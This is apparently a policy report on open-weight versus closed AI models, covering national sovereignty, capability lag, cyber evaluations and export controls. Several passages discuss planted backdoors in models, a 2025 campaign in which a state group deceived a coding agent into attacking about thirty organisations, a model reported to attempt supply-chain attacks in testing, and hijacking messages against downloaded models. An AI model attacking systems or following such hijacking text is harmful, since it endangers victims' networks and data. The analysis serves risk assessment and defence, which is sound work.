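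The other objection is that having only a model's weights limits what a country can do next. It can train the last published Qwen further, but it can't rebuild the model with a different mix of data or a new design. If the developer stops publishing, or publishes on terms the country can't accept, the country may be unable to make further progress.

To show that an alternative is possible, Lin and colleagues built a reranker, a model that sorts search results by how well they answer a question. They trained it from scratch on 287 billion tokens of public text. Training took about 1,600 chip-hours on one server with eight H100 chips, which comes to about $3,200 at $2 per chip-hour. On a standard set of search tests, the model scored 0.641 out of 1, ahead of the Qwen rerankers (0.615 at best) and just behind GPT-6.1 Sol (0.653).

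This is good evidence for one narrow tool, but it barely applies to a model that drafts laws or writes software. The researchers say competing with the big labs in every area would be unrealistic. They also had to decide how far back to trace the data, and chose to start from well-known public collections that others had assembled.

Lin and colleagues concede that openness and sovereignty are different. A lab can publish nothing and still control its model completely, while a country with all the published data may lack the chips or staff to use it. By their account, full openness isn't strictly necessary for sovereignty. It matters most to a country that wants to build on work it could not have done alone.

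### Apertus and OLMo

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in September 2025, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The data contains 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and the developers left out material from websites that had opted out of AI crawling.

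The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It also published the data, the code and copies of the model from different stages of training, so researchers can see when an ability or a bias appeared. A separate tool finds passages in the training data that match the wording of an OLMo answer, but no one outside Alibaba can check Qwen's answers against its training data in this way.

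OLMo 3 and Apertus both cost far less than a frontier model. Training the larger OLMo 3 took 1,024 H100 chips about 56 days, or roughly $2.8m at $2 per chip-hour. At the same price, a rough estimate for the larger Apertus is $9m. This uses the usual rule that training takes six calculations per weight per token, for a total of 6.3 trillion trillion calculations. That is about 4.4 million chip-hours if each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, which made up most of the $40m that Thomson cost.

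Both models are also much weaker than the best open-weight ones. On basic tests of language and common sense, the larger Apertus scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. OLMo 3's reasoning version came close to Qwen3-32B in mathematics but scored a little under 60% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On the same test, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91% and Kimi K2 Thinking, released the same month as OLMo 3, at 84%. The testing methods differ, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

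Size and money account for much of the difference, since Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as the larger Apertus. Openness may also contribute, because a developer that has to show its data can't quietly use pirated books, and one that respects opt-outs has less text to train on.

### A weaker model that one can inspect

A public service also has to consider ordinary mistakes. Suppose a ministry uses AI to read 100,000 benefit claims a year. If a fully open model misreads 6% of them and a stronger open-weight model misreads 2%, choosing the fully open model means 4,000 more errors. In return, the ministry gets protection against hidden behaviour, which nobody has yet found in a major Chinese model.

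But ordinary errors and planted ones do different kinds of harm. With ordinary errors, staff can sample the claims, estimate the error rate and correct the mistakes. An attacker would choose the moment and the target, so a backdoor might do nothing for three years and then cause damage in one day. A low error rate in testing doesn't measure that risk, and the stronger model may be the wrong choice for a power grid even if it is the right one for benefit claims.

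A published dataset also gives only a limited understanding of a model. Someone reading day and night would need tens of thousands of years to read the Apertus data. Researchers can search it for a known problem, but a poisoned document may look like any other web page, and they can't tell from the data how the model combined them into a particular answer.

A country can use different models for different tasks. Lin and colleagues expect early systems to combine a stronger proprietary model that plans the work with fully open models that do the searching. A foreign ministry could instead divide the work by risk, using a fully open model to search its confidential archives and a retrained Qwen to translate public documents.

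## How do open models compare with closed ones in ability and safety?

The strongest models a country can download are still weaker than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared the two groups on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models of different ages on one scale. The closed model Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American one, Ergo, which Amazon had published two days earlier, scored 323.

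### How to count the gap in months

A 31-point gap is hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert it into time. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Ergo was 177 days behind because it only matches Claude Fable 5, which was released in June.

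Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages the lag between open and closed models over every day, rather than measuring it only on the days open models are released, when they compare best. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index, which combines many tests. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

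Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random selections of the test results, and counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag rises to six months. Raschka's rule is closer to this stricter one, so the 93 days in December are better compared with six months than with four.

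Open models seem to have gained on closed ones since the spring. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap on Epoch's index at five points on 1 September. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it took the scores from Epoch.

The gap may not keep closing, though. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that open models' lag would reach zero on the same day that Raschka measured it at 93 days. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, didn't trust this forecast and repeated the calculation on 18 tests. The average lag across those tests had stayed at just under five months throughout.

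### Why the lag depends on the task

Evaluators have given very different lags for one and the same model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used Artificial Analysis's main index. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran its own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

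| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| US tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| US cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| British cyber tests, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| British cyber tests, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

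AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A simulated attack is a series of steps, and a model that gets stuck on one can't continue. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI also has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as the weaker evidence.

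Developers can also train a model to do well on public tests. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because companies that host open models for testers run them badly. Epoch adds that the true gap may also be larger because closed labs don't always release their best models.

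When AI is improving quickly, a lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind, a difference that would be noticeable to a factory using a model to check assembly work from photographs.

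Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-to-seven-month lead means closed models can finish tasks about two and a half times as long. The newest models have since beaten that trend.

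### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights by the 27th. Between those dates, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking skills and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model. The most serious result is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it for none of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 on average.

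The other test was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps from first access to full control and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table also includes results from AISI's tests of earlier closed models on the same network.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 11 | 0 |
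| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Best closed models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 therefore got about as far as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. Its single complete attack still matters because no model had managed one before April. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

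The network was also easier than a real one. Nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a way in. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

Testers ran the closed American models without their safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 was tested with its own safeguards, which didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The gap in what a criminal could use is therefore smaller than the gap in scores, because the criminal can use all of Kimi K3's abilities but has to get around the closed models' safeguards to use all of theirs.

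### How far closed models have moved since July

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

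By then The Last Ones was too easy to distinguish between the best models, and AISI had built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

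AISI again turned the models' safeguards off, and Zero Energy had no active defenders either. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody knows how Kimi K3.1 Pro would do. But an open model that had only just caught up with July's closed models would probably fail, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them and it failed.

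### Which national uses need the best model?

A tax office that wants letters summarised needs a model that does it well enough. Once an open model can, a better closed one adds little. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, so the office has to wait that long once, and public bodies often take longer than that to buy software. The same is mostly true of translation, drafting, searching records and answering routine questions.

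Open models can now do a good deal of paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

Mozilla compares open and closed models using data from METR, which measures the length of software tasks a model can finish by the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. It concludes that either kind of model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

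This is too generous, because the measure is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. If half the results were wrong, an office would have to check everything. But most office requests would take a person minutes rather than hours, and both open and closed models are far more reliable on tasks that short.

Cyber defence is different because what counts as "well enough" depends on the attacker and keeps rising. A country that protects its power grid with an open model may face a hostile state using something like GPT-6.2 Astra, and it will stay months behind for as long as open models trail closed ones.

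Most attackers don't have the best models, though. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new. A defender with an open model is on roughly equal terms with them.

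Scientific research falls somewhere in between. A laboratory can use an open model to sort its data and write its software. But if it is competing with a foreign laboratory for a result, a few months' delay can let the other laboratory reach it first, and the best model's extra ability matters most on the hardest problems.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge, alongside negotiated access to closed ones. A country can use a closed model to search its networks for flaws while it has access. If it loses that access, as Europe did in June, it can continue with an open model, though less effectively.

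### The case against publishing powerful models

A lab that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, block requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. It loses these powers once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it without monitoring and remove the safeguards the developer trained into it. AISI writes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

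This objection is difficult for Tsai because it and his own argument both rely on the fact that nobody can take back a downloaded model. That protects a ministry from a kill switch, but it also lets a ransomware gang keep its copy. AISI lists training, auditing and access measures that could reduce the risk, but says that no current approach guarantees safety.

The risk often falls on people who don't benefit. If Alibaba or a European lab publishes a powerful model, an Italian manufacturer may gain a good assistant, while a clinic in a country that had no part in the decision may lose its patient records.

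Open models can already do some real damage. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A lab that keeps a model on its own machines can refuse such requests or notice the pattern, but GLM-5.3's developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

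Supervision by a closed model's developer has exposed misuse at least once. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group deceived Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent this, but the company detected and disclosed the campaign. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, the victims would have had to discover the attacks themselves.

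On this view, the lag between closed and open models is useful. AISI calls it preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can fix flaws before everyone has a similar tool. In July, AISI put the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag stayed at the six to seven months that Barry measured in October, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear in May or June 2027. Few governments could secure their hospitals and water companies by then. This date is only an illustration, because AISI warned in July that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

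### What the defenders of open models reply

On 24 July 2026, the day after the Kimi K3 assessment, 35 companies, including Microsoft, Palantir, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla, warned Washington not to restrict open models too heavily in a joint statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer explains why it signed and quotes the statement's view that openness could prove to be among the best ways of making AI safe and secure. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the statement and wrote: "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty." Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, as well as to the closed labs.

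Krikorian is answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Amodei argued that once a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access. Krikorian replies that revoking access only affects a lab's own customers, and that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". The 2025 espionage campaign is a clear counterexample, because the group behind it used Anthropic's service. Criminals who buy resold access to closed models also depend on the labs, which can try to cut them off.

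Krikorian's other points are stronger. The companies that publish the most capable open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are mostly beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. Attackers would therefore still have many models to use under American restrictions. This is a good argument that one country can't solve the problem alone, but it doesn't make publishing a more dangerous model safe. Krikorian also points out that developers can turn the same model into a scam-call operation or a nurses' advice line, depending on the software they build around it. Regulating that software would help with honest developers, but not with criminal gangs, which write their own.

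The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a tool available to both. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, thinks Delangue overstates this. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

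The NCSC's experience supports Papadatos's view for now. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers had issued fixes at a record rate over the summer, and attacks had not risen to match. The marked rise in attacks came two months later. Still, the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools that the NCSC said gave them no new abilities, so the damage so far comes mostly from speed and low cost.

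Defenders of openness have a reasonable case for today's open models. These models help attackers do more of what they already did, and they can't be withdrawn. The case for publishing an open model that could break into a well-secured network for $168 is much weaker.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to Tsai's advice to use existing open models, but it does apply to a plan for Europe to match the best closed models and release the results. An Italian ministry that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gives attackers nothing new, because they can download the same file. A European lab that trained a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and published its weights would give them something new. Europe might have to keep the hacking abilities out of such a model or withhold its weights.

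China may also decide not to release the models that Europe would be downloading. Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open-weight models approach Mythos's level of risk, China may find them "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

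## Could the supply of new open models stop?

Nobody can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded, but the model will fall behind newer ones. An Italian company that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro today is about three months behind the best closed models. If it still runs the same model in December 2027, it will be about fifteen months behind. To keep up, it needs better open models, and most of the strongest come from a handful of Chinese companies. Beijing could forbid those companies to publish, Washington could make it harder for them to train anything worth publishing, or the companies could choose to stop.

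### The talks in Beijing

Alibaba took part in talks about limiting foreign access months before Tsai recommended open models in Turin. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes meetings the commerce ministry led over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai. They discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said the talks covered both open and closed models, though any limits might apply only to future models. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was still consulting AI companies, as well as chip companies, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

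Reuters also reported one form such limits might take. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed three levels of control, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

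Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers concluded that China had settled the question in favour of open models after President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that "we must encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". But Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models.

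Beijing could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials found the risk acceptable. They had reasons to allow it, since open models put Chinese technology into offices around the world, bring customers to Chinese cloud companies and undercut expensive American services. Open models also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves.

Webster doubts that a fear of dissidents would change the government's mind. Dissidents would still have to reach people through platforms that the state watches closely, and running the best models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on China itself is a more plausible reason for a clampdown.

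### What the October draft would do

Two months later, the Chinese government proposed controls that put cyberattacks near the top. On 16 October, nine days after Tsai's speech in Turin, the ministries of commerce (MOFCOM) and of science and technology published a draft addition to China's list of controlled exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official text, covers 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence to export "restricted" ones.

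The text exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A European company that has downloaded Kimi K3 therefore has nothing to fear from the draft. For future models, the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the rules in answers published the same day:

| What a Chinese company does | How the draft would treat it |
|---|---|
| Keeps an already published model online | Outside the controls |
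| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Inside the controls, but an automatic licence is possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Inside the controls, normally with an ordinary licence |

The spokesperson described the automatic licence as roughly "file it and export it", so publishing a restricted model would normally require some paperwork but no decision by an official.

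The draft is much stricter about the alternative Tsai described in Paris, in which a developer keeps its model closed but gives one customer the weights privately. If a Dutch bank wanted to run Qwen4-Max on its own servers, Alibaba would have to agree and then get a licence from Beijing. It could sell the bank access over the internet without a licence. The draft would therefore give Beijing a say over some of the arrangements that would make foreign customers independent of Chinese services.

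Only the largest models seem to count as restricted. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) puts the threshold at two trillion parameters (weights). Kimi K3 and Qwen4-Max exceed it, while the small Qwen models are far below it. Size may not be the only test, since DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets by their ranking.

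The prohibited list could matter more in the long run. Some of it hardly affects Europe, such as the models trained on China's most sensitive national data that Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions. But the list also includes technology that uses AI to generate malicious code. A general model that became good enough at writing attacks might therefore be prohibited, and an automatic licence for restricted technology would not cover it.

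The public could comment until 15 November, and the list still appeared to be a draft in early December. But a registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final version comes into force, companies must register before they export any listed technology, including when they license Chinese technology for use abroad. They must state the recipient, country, purpose and price. This requirement suits a sale to one customer better than a file that anyone can download. Even so, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

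### Is Beijing closing the tap?

The draft alarmed many people who rely on Chinese models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, describes start-ups and research institutions that fear Beijing may cut off the supply. Thorbecke herself is calmer. She thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models but isn't doing so now. Mark Witzke's warning is about more dangerous models still to come.

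Events since October support Thorbecke. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download within a week of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It is probably well above the two-trillion threshold, because Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further. Alibaba published its small Qwen4 model a month later. It kept Qwen4-Max closed, but it had commercial reasons for that, and nothing public suggests that the government told it to.

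Still, an automatic licence is a weaker protection than having no licence requirement. The commerce ministry says it will keep adjusting the list as technology develops. It presents this as a way to remove outdated items, but the changes could equally make a licence harder to get. Once the system exists, officials will know which large models are coming and be able to refuse their licence applications. China is preparing the legal basis for blocking a model in advance, whereas the United States needed an unusual legal argument to block Claude Fable 5.

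Beijing could also stop a release without passing a law. A phone call to Alibaba might be enough, and the public might never learn why the model didn't appear.

### What Washington has done about Chinese models

American politicians have argued about Chinese open models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Within weeks, several federal departments and states, including Texas and New York, banned DeepSeek from government devices. The defence policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. A much broader bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, which has not become law, would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology. On some readings, it would have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime.

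The bans that did take effect apply only to American governments' own use. They don't stop private companies, in the United States or abroad, from running Qwen. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration chose to compete instead, by encouraging American companies to publish open models that the rest of the world would want to use.

American labs have also tried to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, which means sending a strong model many questions and training another model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Closing such accounts may slow Chinese developers, but nobody outside those companies knows by how much. These developers can also train on the answers of other open models, and much of their progress comes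 from their own research.

A wider American ban would still affect Europe. Hugging Face is an American company, and a court or agency could order it to remove Chinese models. The files would remain on thousands of private machines and on ModelScope, Alibaba's download site. A bigger problem for Tsai's advice might be that some European companies with American customers would avoid Chinese models to protect their sales, even if no European law required it.

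### The American rule on rented chips

The United States can do more to reduce the supply of Chinese models by limiting the chips used to train them. It already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have got around this ban by renting such chips in other countries, often in Southeast Asia, and using them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so the ban on physical exports did not clearly cover these rentals.

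On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries now have to identify who is using the chips. Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires additional licences, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, so a Chinese company can't simply rent through a subsidiary in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the department's stated aim of undermining such companies' ability to train advanced models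 on American chips.

The rule is "interim final", meaning the department put it into force immediately, without first asking for comments. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain the new licences. The full effect on Chinese labs may therefore not show until next year.

If losing rented chips cut Moonshot's supply from 10,000 chips to 2,500, a rough calculation suggests that training a new model would take 289 days instead of 72. American labs would have released several new models before the longer run finished. The calculation is for a model with as many active weights as Kimi K3 (104 billion), trained on 40 trillion tokens. On the same assumptions as the estimate for Apertus, but counting only active weights, the training would need about 17 million chip-hours.

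Losing three-quarters of its chips would therefore delay Moonshot's next model by about seven months, not prevent it. The delay could be longer, because developers also use chips for failed experiments, or shorter, because they find more efficient ways to train and can buy Chinese chips.

The shortage could also make Chinese companies more willing to publish their models. Webster points out that a company with too few chips to serve its users loses less by letting them run its model elsewhere. Europe might then keep receiving Chinese open models, each further behind the best American models than the last.

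It is uncertain how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it as an important step (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026), and senators have proposed tougher laws. But President Trump left for Asia, expecting to meet Xi, on the day the Commerce Department issued the rule. He suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If the government did hold back then to protect a trade truce, it may do so again.

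### When publishing stops paying

As with Alibaba, other developers have less reason to release open models once they lead the field. Suppose a small lab sells $100m of access to its model each year and would lose 30% of those sales by giving the weights away. Losing $30m would be worth it if the release attracted investors and researchers and made the lab known to engineers. A leading lab with $5bn in sales would lose $1.5bn at the same rate, and it would gain less from the publicity because it is already well known.

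A company can quickly change its mind about releasing open models, as Meta has. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", and for a time most people built on Meta's Llama models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 the company launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. In October, according to a headline in Caixin, it released an open model and called it America's strongest. A country that had planned around Llama in 2024 would have had to change its plans at least once.

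Some Chinese developers now face more pressure to earn money. Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax has since restricted commercial use of one of its models, but Z.ai still publishes its best ones.

Commercial decisions threaten the overall supply less than government decisions do, because companies make them separately. If five Chinese labs each had a 30% chance of closing their models next year, and decided independently, the chance that all five would do so is about one in 400. The true figure is higher because the labs would influence one another. But a single order from Beijing could stop all five on the same day. Even a 10% chance of such an order would be a much larger risk, and adding a sixth Chinese supplier would not reduce it.

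### Who else publishes open models?

Europe would have somewhere else to go. Several American companies and one large European one publish models that can do serious work:

| Developer | Open model | Reason for doubt about the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (US) | Ergo, December 2026 | It has only just begun to compete at this level |
| Meta (US) | A new model in October 2026 | It has changed policy twice, and its Llama 4 licence shut out European companies |
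| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 family, from December 2025 | Its main business is chips, and it competes here with its own customers |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss, August 2025 | It earns its money from closed models |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | It has far less computing power than its rivals |

Nvidia probably has the most lasting reason to publish. It sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains from more open models even if people choose a competitor's. It also releases much of its training data and many of its methods, which makes Nemotron more useful than Qwen to a country that wants to build the next model itself. Amazon's reason is similar to Alibaba's, since both rent out computers.

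Raschka's comparison from 3 December gives a rough idea of what Europe would lose by switching. If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing that morning, the best open model from a company still publishing would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was about 12 weeks further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is a modest loss for most users, but the estimate is based on one index and on a model that was two days old. The loss would have been larger a week earlier, before Amazon published Ergo.

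Switching to American open models would bring back part of the dependence that Tsai warned about. The US government couldn't recall Ergo from a European data centre, but it could influence whether Amazon publishes a successor. American export rules generally exclude published technology, much as the Chinese draft would. But the administration can still pressure a company before it releases a model, as it did when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, a closed model.

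The Chinese and American governments might stop publication at about the same time, because both worry that powerful models will help people break into computer systems. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. Nobody has announced a joint limit on open weights, but a serious attack with an open model could push both governments towards one. A country that had split its purchases between China and America would then lose both sources of new models.

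Mistral would then matter a great deal. Its Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights and a licence with few restrictions. But Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, when the biggest American labs were using 100,000 or more. Mistral also keeps some models closed because it needs revenue. The institutions behind the Swiss Apertus and the American OLMo face less commercial pressure, but their models are much weaker.

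### How long would the last copy last?

Suppose all new releases stopped and a country had to manage with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Mozilla's estimate that the length of software tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months shows how fast the country would fall behind if that pace continued:

| Time since the last open release | Lag behind closed models | Length of tasks closed models could handle, compared with the copy |
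|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 9 months | 3 times |
| 1 year | 15 months | 7 times |
| 2 years | 27 months | 30 times |

These figures describe the distance to the frontier, but the copy wouldn't get any worse at summarising a letter. Its knowledge of the world would go out of date, though a tax office could give it the current law with each question. Further training also helps. Thomson, which started from a Qwen model released in February 2026, scored higher than July's Kimi K3 on tests by Thomson's developers. A country with tens of millions of euros and the right staff could therefore keep an old model useful for longer in selected fields.

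Security would be harder to maintain. Attackers can download the same model and spend as long as they like looking for messages that hijack it. Each message they find keeps working until the country retrains the model or adds a filter, whereas a closed lab can fix a problem for all its customers at once.

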